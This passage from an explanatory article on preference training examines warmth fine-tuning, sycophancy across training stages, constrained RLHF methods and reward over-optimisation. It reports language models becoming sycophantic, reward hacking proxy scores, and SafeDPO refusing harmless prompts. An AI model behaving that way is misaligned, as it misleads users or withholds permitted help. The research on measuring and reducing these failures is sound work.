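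Fine-tuning may also have had an effect beyond that of selecting the winning messages. If a share p of messages contain disinformation, at most a share 2p of pairs include such a message, so choosing a winner from each pair can at most double the frequency of disinformation in the training data. Yet disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. Chance could explain the excess, as could the extra training on the audience's reasons. A run fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would help to separate these explanations.

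### Warmth and accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) did include a control of this kind, so it shows that training for one quality can lower another. But it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and involved no preference score, so it can't show that maximising one has this effect.

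Researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, ranging in size from Llama-8B to Llama-70B and GPT-4o. On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 4.9 points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and about 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

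For the control, the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, concise style and trained three of the models on those. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the fall in accuracy. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain it either, because a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Telling a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

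The training data may also help explain the lost accuracy. If GPT-4o followed its instructions, each rewritten reply was warmer than the original and no less accurate. Those replies would resemble answer D in the headache example, which kept the useful plan and removed the danger. A single answer could then be both warm and accurate, and the lost accuracy would be a case of omission, because the training rewarded imitating a style and never tested whether answers to new questions were correct.

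This argument depends on the quality of the rewrites, of which the researchers checked a random sample of 50. They suggest that warmth and avoiding contradiction often occur together in human writing, so a model that learns one may also learn the other.

The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests on one of the larger models would not have found a problem.

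Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report a different safety result, that warmth fine-tuning made models easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful answers). Both findings could be right if warm models still refuse plainly harmful requests but comply with disguised or more persistent ones. Cheung and Yang also tried training data in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, to test whether the problem comes from warmth itself or from how developers build the examples.

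### How much preference training adds

The warm models became more sycophantic without any preference score, so a sycophantic assistant is not in itself evidence that preference training caused the problem. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters. These ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. The researchers tested for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions, where the user either made a wrong claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", or objected after the model had answered.

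Counting changed answers can mislead here because the count depends on both how far a claim moves the model and how sure the model was beforehand. Suppose a base model favours the right answer over B by 1 on a log-odds scale, and the user's claim shifts the log-odds by 1.5 towards B, so the model changes its answer. If the finished assistant favours the right answer by 4 and the claim shifts the log-odds by 3, it keeps its answer, even though the claim moved it twice as far. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the initial lead and the shift separately, and compared versions at similar levels of certainty.

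Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, especially when the claim came from a professor rather than an unreliable person, so preference training can't have created that tendency. However, base models largely kept their answers when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

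Even this may begin before preference training, since some of those later versions had only had supervised fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues review studies that reached different conclusions. A 2022 study by Perez and colleagues found that RLHF neither increased nor reduced large models' tendency to agree with a user's opinions. In 2026, Blank and colleagues found that models' tendency to give in to challenges grew mainly during preference training.

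The results may differ partly because some models start out surer of their answers, which limits the damage a biased score can do. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake scores 1 point more than correcting it, and η = 1. If the reference model agrees half the time, training raises that share to 73%. If it agrees 1% of the time, the share rises only to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears when the reference model is confident regardless of what the user believes.

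Preference training does not always change a second quality. Lamparth and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model's factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at their starting levels under ordinary preference training and shifted only when the researchers added a length penalty.

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, RLHF raised large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the gain grew with model size. But the preference score already took some account of honesty, because the instructions told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose replies that were both helpful and honest.

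The same models also did better on most tests of general ability. Those with 13 or 52 billion parameters improved on questions asked without worked examples, while much smaller models got worse. RLHF also improved programming in models that had first been fine-tuned on code. The larger models may have done better partly because the researchers had collected the preference data using 52-billion-parameter models. Smaller models write different sorts of answers, so the preference scores may have been less reliable for them.

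Making a model larger does not reliably protect every quality. Accuracy fell in all five models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer, including the largest. *EvalSafetyGap* describes the effect of scale on sycophancy as dependent on the setting, and lists model family, preference data and test design as possible confounders. Controlled evidence on large models is limited. The preference-training experiments described here used models of at most 52 billion parameters, and the experiment that included Llama-70B and GPT-4o used supervised fine-tuning instead.

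## The case for a floor under the second quality

In the example based on the GPT-4o update, raising the weight on users' thumbs-up ratings from 20% to 40% made a flattering reply outrank a correction. A developer could hardly have foreseen this, because they can't tell from a weight of 40% how much flattery will follow. With a constraint, the developer sets the lowest acceptable level of the second quality instead of the weight, and training searches for a weight that keeps the model above that level.

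One argument for a floor is that people can state a minimum more easily than a weight. Agnihotri and colleagues observe that users seldom give explicit weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply. The answer depends on the scales of the two scores, which are arbitrary. A minimum such as "at least as harmless as the current model in half of all comparisons" means the same thing on any scale.

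The other argument is that a fixed weight suits only one stage of training. Suppose the developer in the three-answer headache example wants expected safety to stay at 0.5 or above. The weight this takes depends on η, the strength of optimisation:

| η | Safety with no floor | Weight needed for a safety of 0.5 | Expected score with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
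| 3 | −1.64 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 5 | −4.87 | 0.21 | 1.16 |

A weight of 0.03 is enough at η = 2, but at η = 3 it leaves safety at −0.89. A weight of 0.21 from the start would keep safety above the floor throughout, but at η = 2 it would limit the score to 0.93. Real training moves away from the reference model gradually, though not through these exact rows, so the right weight is likely to change along the way. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If every preference score doubled, the weight needed at η = 3 would rise from 0.12 to 0.45, while the floor would stay at 0.5.

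### Safe RLHF step by step

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models by combining RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, an older field that maximises a reward subject to constraints. They believed they were the first to do so. Their method has several successors, many of which start from its formulation.

The first step is to label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a complete, well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Raters therefore no longer have to weigh the two qualities against each other by an unstated standard.

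Dai and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness choices and a cost model to the harmlessness choices, with higher costs for more harmful answers. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such a score no natural zero, which makes it hard to set a cap. They supplied a zero by also fitting the cost model to the safe and unsafe labels, as though each answer were being compared with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The estimated probability that an answer with cost c is harmful is then 1 / (1 + exp(−c)). A cost of 0 corresponds to 50%, a cost of 2 to 88% and a cost of −2 to 12%.

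Ideally, training would maximise the expected reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they capped the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin.

To enforce the cap, they used the Lagrangian method, which turns a constrained problem into a weighted one. The language model trains on reward minus λ times cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the thermostat-like weight described earlier. Updates to the model alternate with updates to λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images and describes its training as similar to the original, gives the rule as

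ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × J

where J is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the cap and α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 0.5 raises λ to 1.05, and a cost 0.5 below the cap lowers it to 0.95. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also shows the combined training loss divided by 1 + λ. At λ = 3, helpfulness therefore has a quarter of the total weight and harm has three quarters, and the total stays at one however large λ becomes.

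Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, through three rounds of this process. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers and added those prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful after training. The paper also reports that the method balanced the two goals better than a fixed weight did. *BeaverTails* (2023) had already found that the approach made Alpaca-7B's answers to hostile prompts less harmful, as scored by a cost model rather than by people.

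A later comparison is less flattering about helpfulness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, trained models with Safe RLHF and with their own method, both from the same supervised starting model. Five annotators rated two answers from each model to 100 test questions:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
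| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

Safety more than doubled, but helpfulness fell by over 40%. That doesn't necessarily contradict the original result. Many of the test questions ask for something harmful, and a model that declines them will look unhelpful on any definition that ignores harm. Kim and colleagues' starting model had also learned from answers in the safety dataset, including unsafe ones, so it may have been more willing to comply than Alpaca-7B. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the helpfulness was lost on harmless questions, where a developer would want to recover it.

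### A constraint finds a weight

The exponential solution from ordinary preference training also gives the ideal result of a constraint. Let s be the second quality and b its floor. The task is to maximise

average of r − β × KL(p ‖ ref), subject to average of s ≥ b

The Lagrangian method adds λ × (average of s − b) to the objective, with λ at or above zero. The term −λb doesn't depend on the model's answers, so it can't affect which model is best. What remains is the ordinary objective with r + λs in place of r, and the earlier derivation applies unchanged:

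p(y) = ref(y) × exp((r(y) + λs(y)) / β) / Z

If the model meets the floor without added weight on s, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the weight at which the average of s equals b. A simple search can find this weight because raising λ never lowers the average of s. By the earlier covariance rule, that average changes at a rate of η times the variance of s, which is never negative. The search fails only if the floor is higher than the model's possible answers allow.

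In the three-answer example at η = 3, a weight of 0.2 raises expected safety from −1.64 to 0.85 and lowers the expected score from 1.84 to 1.02. The share of C, the plan with the double dose, drops from 43.5% to 2.1%. Setting a floor of 0.85 on expected safety would produce the same model as choosing a weight of 0.2.

At the optimum, a constraint acts as a weighted sum, but it has the advantage that developers don't have to guess the weight. With a floor of 0.5 and an initial weight λ of 0.05, the update rule from *Safe RLHF-V* with α = 10 gives λ values of 0.08, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 at successive updates. By the last update, safety is within 0.01 of the floor. If a new reward model or a weaker KL penalty makes the old weight wrong, the same rule finds a new one.

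The final λ also shows how quickly the score, after the KL penalty, falls as the floor rises. At λ = 0.2, raising the floor by 0.01 lowers that score by about 0.002. If λ climbs to 50, either the last small gain in safety is greatly reducing usefulness, or the floor may be impossible to meet.

That search assumed the model adjusts fully to each new weight before the next update. In practice the model takes small steps and λ responds to recent costs, so λ can keep rising after the model has changed enough. The model then stays further below the cap than it needs to until λ falls, and may then exceed the cap again. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a dissertation on constrained learning, warns that Lagrangian methods often satisfy their constraints weakly or oscillate. A run that stops at an arbitrary moment may therefore not be at the solution the formula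 describes.

### What followed Safe RLHF

Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computation that constrained training needs, or to strengthen its guarantee. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for needing a lot of both, because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation. The same paper also describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the cap on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

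SafeDPO requires that no answer be unsafe, a requirement Dai and colleagues had relaxed. Kim and colleagues assign every unsafe answer a score of minus infinity. The exponential of that score is zero, so the ideal model never gives an unsafe answer and divides the probability among the safe answers according to their usefulness. If C counts as unsafe in the headache example, then at η = 3 the model gives A 4.8% of the time and B 95.2%, so expected safety and expected score are both 0.95. The softer floor with λ = 0.2 allowed a higher expected score of 1.02, but only because the model still sometimes gave C.

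The method edits the preference data and then runs a version of DPO, with no separate reward or cost model. If raters judged the more helpful answer in a pair safe, the method leaves the pair unchanged. If only the less helpful answer is safe, it swaps the two so that training favours the safe one. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart during training without changing the ideal solution.

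The proof assumes that the reference model gives some safe answer to every prompt with at least a minimum probability. Kim and colleagues consider this assumption mild, since a refusal can always count as a safe answer. But refusing can also be the easiest way to satisfy the constraint.

Kim and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Some of the harmless prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-5.1 judged the answers:

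| Training | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmful prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the bad examples achieved little, which supports acting on safety directly. SafeDPO responded correctly to every harmful prompt but refused 31 harmless ones, while Safe RLHF refused 8. The researchers attribute this to the strict constraint, which may make a model cautious about anything that resembles a harmful request.

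The table is weaker evidence for constraints than it looks, because training for harmlessness alone did nearly as well as Safe RLHF, with a difference of two refusals and six harmful prompts. The benefit of a constraint should appear in how useful the permitted answers are, which refusal counts measure only crudely.

SafeDPO did not completely exclude unsafe answers in the main experiment. On about 3,000 test prompts, GPT-4 judged all its answers harmless, but a cost model classified only about 97% as harmless. The proof describes the ideal solution, which finite training on imperfect labels only approximates.

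### MOPO and floors on preferences

Agnihotri and colleagues call their method multi-objective preference optimisation (MOPO). It maximises the probability, minus a KL penalty, that the model's answers beat a comparison model's on a primary quality such as helpfulness. On each secondary quality, the probability of winning must not fall below a floor. With a floor of 0.5 on harmlessness, for example, the model's answers must win at least half of the harmlessness comparisons. Like DPO, MOPO trains directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, although the researchers used reward models to evaluate the results.

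The solution has the same exponential form, with win probabilities in place of r and s. For each answer in the dataset, the method computes the ratio of its probability under the ideal model to its probability under the reference model. It then trains the language model to imitate the answers, weighting each answer by that ratio.

Win rates estimated from limited data contain errors, and Agnihotri and colleagues point out that these errors matter more for the constrained qualities. Training on the primary quality mainly depends on which answers are better, but whether a model meets a floor depends on the actual level of the secondary quality, so an overestimate can make a model pass when it should fail. MOPO therefore uses a pessimistic estimate. It finds the reweighting of the data that makes the secondary quality look worst, with the KL divergence from the original data limited to ε.

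The researchers set ε to 0.15, which is a wide margin. If the model wins 60% of its recorded comparisons for harmlessness, the worst reweighting permitted by that ε lowers the figure to 33%. To pass a floor of 50%, the model would need to win about 75%. The margin also doesn't shrink as data accumulate, whereas with 1,000 comparisons an ordinary 95% confidence interval around 60% would extend only about three points either way. Agnihotri and colleagues considered a conventional method of resampling the data, but it takes too much computation.

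They compared MOPO with several other methods on five models, training each for helpfulness and harmlessness. MODPO optimises a weighted sum of the two rewards, and PARM lets the user supply weights when the model answers. The normalised scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were:

| Model | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
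| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both qualities every time and PARM on four of the five models. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.01 to 0.06, so the smaller differences could be noise. The results were more mixed with humour as a third goal. PARM scored higher than MOPO for harmlessness on all five models, and for all three qualities on the smallest. The evaluated answers were only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words, which leaves little room for a harmful plan to develop.

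It isn't clear that the floor explains MOPO's lead. If a constraint is a weighted sum with a better weight, it should mostly trade one quality for the other, but on Zephyr-7B MOPO scored 0.18 higher than MODPO on both. Something else probably contributed, and stronger optimisation is a good candidate. Every 500 steps, MOPO replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, so the KL penalty no longer holds the model near the original. If each stage reached its ideal solution, the effects would multiply, and three stages at η = 1 would produce the same model as one stage at η = 3. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model would help separate the two explanations.

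Agnihotri and colleagues also argue that weighted sums can't recover the full Pareto front, the set of outcomes where neither quality can improve without making the other worse. In their small synthetic test, DPO trained on data labelled by a weighted sum missed large parts of the front, while a constrained method came close to it. Each weight yields only one outcome, but a developer can try several weights.

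If the model must always give the same answer, even trying many weights can miss an answer on the front. Suppose a fourth headache answer, E, has a score of 1.5 and a safety of −1. It is on the front because it beats B on score and C on safety. But no weight makes E the best of the three, because E beats B only if the weight is below 0.25 and beats C only if the weight is above 0.375. A safety floor of −1 would select E.

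However, a language model can vary its answers. If it gives B two thirds of the time and C one third, its average safety is also −1, but its average score is higher, at 1.67. With such mixtures included, E is no longer on the front, and for every outcome that a floor on average safety can reach, some weight reaches it too. The argument that weights miss some outcomes is therefore weak for KL-penalised training. A developer might still prefer E to a model that recommends a double dose a third of the time, but a floor on average safety would not express that preference.

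### Whether the floor can sink

Agnihotri and colleagues say that the exact thresholds are unknown in practice, so every 500 steps MOPO resets each floor to a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the model achieved. The floor on harmlessness therefore rises if the model has improved on it, and falls if the model has slipped to just above the current floor.

If the fraction is 0.9, a model that fell to its floor before every reset would have only 35% of its original level after ten resets. In the headache example, safety is 0.67 after a stage of training at η = 1. Further stages at that strength would push the model towards C and down to the floor each time, so safety could fall to 0.23 after ten resets. The model would never have violated its current constraint by more than the search for λ allows.

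The published settings make this loss much smaller. The fraction is 0.9995, and 10,000 training steps contain at most 20 resets, so in the worst case the floor keeps 99% of its original level. A win rate of 60% would fall to 59.4%. But this protection depends on the settings, because the algorithm sets no fixed minimum for the floor. A longer run or a smaller fraction could lower it further.

The pessimistic estimate could more than cancel the drift, because the new floor comes from the earlier model's ordinary estimate, while the current model has to pass on its pessimistic one. If the earlier model had a win rate of 60%, the next floor would be just under 60%, and the current model would need a measured win rate of about 83% to pass it with ε = 0.15. After a few resets, the floor would be impossible to reach.

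However, the paper prints a training formula with the opposite sign from the one it derives. As printed, the formula finds the most favourable reweighting of the data, so a model could fall from 60% to about 33% and still pass, even with a fraction of 0.9995. This may only be a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method should check the code, because the sign determines whether the estimate tightens or loosens the floor.

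Agnihotri and colleagues defend the moving floor on practical grounds. They prove that a sufficiently high threshold guarantees an outcome on the Pareto front, but they consider this condition too conservative because it may exclude many good outcomes. It would also require re-evaluating all candidate models at every step. Resetting the floor avoids a search over thresholds, and they report that the final scores remained stable even with poor choices of the fraction and the reset interval. Those results are reassuring, but they don't show how far the floor could fall in other runs.

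The researchers adopted the moving floor because they didn't know what minimum to state, which also weakens the argument that people can easily state one. Another of their experiments, which set lower and upper limits on the length of answers, gives the argument more support. Length has a familiar unit, the limits stayed fixed, and the average length stayed within them while helpfulness improved. For harmlessness, a developer could combine the two approaches by letting the floor rise with the model but never fall below a fixed win rate against the original reference model, though someone would still have to choose that win rate.

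## The case for stopping before the score misleads

A floor on harmlessness works only if the developer can say how much harmlessness is enough, and MOPO's moving floors show that this can be hard. Another approach is to limit the preference score itself. In the three-answer headache example, safety rose with the preference score until the score reached about 0.79, then began to fall. On this view, a preference score is a good guide over some range, and training should stop raising it at the end of that range. That point is hard to find because the score keeps rising past it.

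### Where true quality peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for a formula to predict when a preference score starts to mislead. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, an arrangement Aouad and colleagues also used later. They then optimised a language model against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters while tracking the gold score.

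Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in the average gold score. The results fitted two curves:

R = d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N selection

R = d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The letters a and b replace the paper's α and β because β already stands for the KL penalty. The values of a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

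The gold score peaks where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × d. The gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

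Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N. These values are invented, but the KL divergence follows from N alone, as ln N − (N − 1)/N:

| Answers to choose from (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 10 answers achieves 83% of the possible gain. Choosing from 60,000 takes far more computation and gives a worse result, even though the proxy score is at its highest.

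For reinforcement learning, a = 1 and b = 0.4 would put the peak at a KL divergence of 20. The location is sensitive to b, and at b = 0.36 the peak would be at 35. But the curve is fairly flat near the top. At c times the best distance, the gain is c × (1 − ln c) of its maximum, whatever a and b are. Stopping at half the best KL divergence therefore loses 5% of the gain, while stopping at twice the best loses 8% and stopping at four times the best loses 39%, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should stop early.

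The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A developer also needs gold scores to fit a and b, and the values fitted for best-of-N don't carry over to reinforcement learning, which reached its peak at a far higher KL divergence.

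The same experiments cast doubt on the KL penalty alone as a remedy. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and a stronger penalty made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

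### DPO and repeated rounds of feedback

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, whose losses instead use a fixed margin between the two answers. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

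With a weak penalty, the models often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. Models trained with IPO deteriorated less, and the largest of them showed little or no over-optimisation.

The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak but don't establish which formula describes it.

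A trained model's loss and how accurately its implied scores ranked new pairs had little relation to its win rate, so a developer watching only those numbers could not have told when the summaries started getting worse. Penalising length didn't remove the peak, and at low KL divergence it made performance worse.

Collecting new choices as the model changes should extend the useful range. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, and each starts with a fresh reward model that is as good as the last, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

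R = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, splitting the distance to the original peak into four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. Each further round would add less, because ln k grows more slowly as k increases.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a gold model of seven billion. Each of the four rounds collected choices between the latest model's answers to 1,000 instructions. The most reliable method kept all the earlier choices and restarted the language model from its supervised version each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. However, most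 methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting mattered because when Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to prolonged optimisation reducing the variety of the model's answers. Starting partway between the old and new models worked better, but it couldn't recover the runs that had deteriorated most. New feedback therefore doesn't make it safe to optimise too far before it arrives, and it helps most if each round stops, or starts again, before the damage builds up.

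### Proxy points for two scores

When training combines several scores, each may stop being useful at a different time, so stopping the whole run may be too early for some and too late for others. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets a separate limit for each score.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two automatic scores compared the model's line with the actual next line. METEOR measured how similar the wording was, counting synonyms as matches. The intent score was 1 if a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

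The researchers first trained models on one score at a time, without a KL penalty. In both cases, overall quality rose and then fell. They used the term "proxy point" for the value of each score at which overall quality peaked.

However, a proxy point found for one score may be wrong when training also uses another. Suppose an assistant has separate scores for detail and reassurance, and raising either one makes its answers about headaches longer. Let T be the sum of the two scores, and let quality be T − T²/20, which peaks at T = 10. If a developer trained for detail alone, the proxy point for detail would be 10 with reassurance fixed at zero, but about 6.7 if each point of detail added half a point of reassurance. If the developer found a proxy point of 10 for each score separately and then trained up to both, T would be 20 and quality would be back at its starting value.

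Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. The surface's peak differed from the two separate proxy points, and using it as the target gave better results. Their experiments used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

They then compared five ways of training. All used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the last three adjusted the weights during training by the Lagrangian method:

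| Method | Aim of training | Effect once a score passes its proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Raise a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty | Keeps rewarding the score |
| PPO-SAT | Reduce the squared distance from each proxy point, with fixed weights | Pulls the score back |
| All-PPO | Raise the weighted sum, with a cap on each score | Pushes the score down |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to GPT-2, with a floor under each score | Mostly ignores the score |
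| ξ-PPO | Stay close to GPT-2, with each score held at its proxy point | Pushes the score down |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the best quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO had overshot its intent target, which the researchers think may explain the difference. Its floor gave training no reason to bring the score back down. All-PPO did keep both scores under their caps, but it performed less well, apparently because its weights swung back and forth during training.

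The comparison was reasonably fair to ordinary PPO, because its fixed weights were the best from ten trial runs, the same number the researchers used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO was also more stable when they trained for three times as long, which fits the idea that fixed weights suit only one length of training.

The targets had to be fairly accurate. When both were set 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved quickly but levelled off at a lower quality. When both were 10% too high, training gave little weight to staying close to GPT-2 and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful.

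The experiment measured "quality" as an average of six other automatic metrics, three for the wording and three for the variety of the text, not by people's opinions of the conversations. The researchers chose these metrics so that Goodhart's law would hold for both scores, and said they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore shows that constraints can keep two scores near the values at which a third measure peaks, if that measure has a peak. It can't show that human judgements of a modern assistant would peak in a similar place or as sharply.

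Finding the targets also required access to the measure of true quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues describe as a weakness of every method they considered. They reduced the computation needed with a version that searches for the targets during a single run by trying a pair, checking the resulting quality and choosing another pair. This version still needs the measure of true quality, and in one example it settled on a local peak instead of the highest one.

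A developer who has the resources to run those checks could also stop training when quality falls. Unlike stopping, the proxy points let the developer hold one score steady while another keeps improving, and perhaps reuse the same targets in later runs.

The choice of true measure also determines which qualities the method protects. If the headache assistant's score measured usefulness correctly and the developer checked only usefulness, there would be no proxy point, and training would continue while safety fell. If the developer checked safety instead and stopped when it was back down to 0.5, the expected score would be about 0.99, compared with 1.13 under a safety floor of 0.5 at η = 3. Stopping gives up more usefulness for the same safety because it limits every change to the model, including the shift from A to B, which is both safer and more useful. But the developer only has to measure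 safety occasionally and doesn't need a cost model that can withstand training.

### When the score holds still and quality doesn't

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO on a larger model, Alpaca-7B, as one of the baselines for their own method. They used a single reward model, ran training several times to find where the gold score peaked, and took the most cautious of the resulting proxy points.

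The constraint held the proxy score near its target, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when over-optimisation begins. The method was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably.

This shouldn't happen in the ideal case. With one score, the model that reaches a given average score while moving as little as possible from the reference model is again the exponential solution, at whichever η produces that average. There is only one such model, so its gold score can't drift. But many other models have the same average proxy score, and their quality can differ greatly. For example, a model that gives only B scores 1, and so does one that gives A two thirds of the time and C one third, with an expected safety of −1.67. A cap on the score can't distinguish between them. Which one training reaches depends on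 the pull towards the reference model, which evidently hadn't yet brought training to the exponential solution when the gold score was still moving.

The result is only limited evidence against ξ-PPO. The researchers replaced the function that limits its weights, because the original adjusted too slowly in their shorter runs. They also used only one reward model, so the experiment could not test the method's main advantage, which is balancing several scores.

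Their own method tries to identify the answers that the reward model can score reliably. It trains the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. If the language model writes a token to which this predictor gives almost no probability in context, training assigns that token a very low value. Other tokens keep their normal values, so the language model can move a long way from its starting point as long as it avoids such tokens.

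The proxy does seem to be more reliable on familiar tokens. In one run, it agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons with only familiar tokens and 58% of those with unfamiliar ones. With all three proxy sizes, the gold score rose throughout training under the new method and finished higher than under any of the alternatives, including a KL penalty.

In another test, GPT-4o compared answers from different stages of training. The model trained with ordinary PPO was slightly better than the starting model halfway through training, but worse by the end. The model trained with the new method improved throughout, and at the end of training it won 62% of its comparisons with the starting model.

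But familiar wording doesn't guarantee a good answer. Every token in the plan with the double dose might be ordinary, including the number of tablets. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and doesn't correct preferences that the reward model learned wrongly.

### Ensembles of reward models

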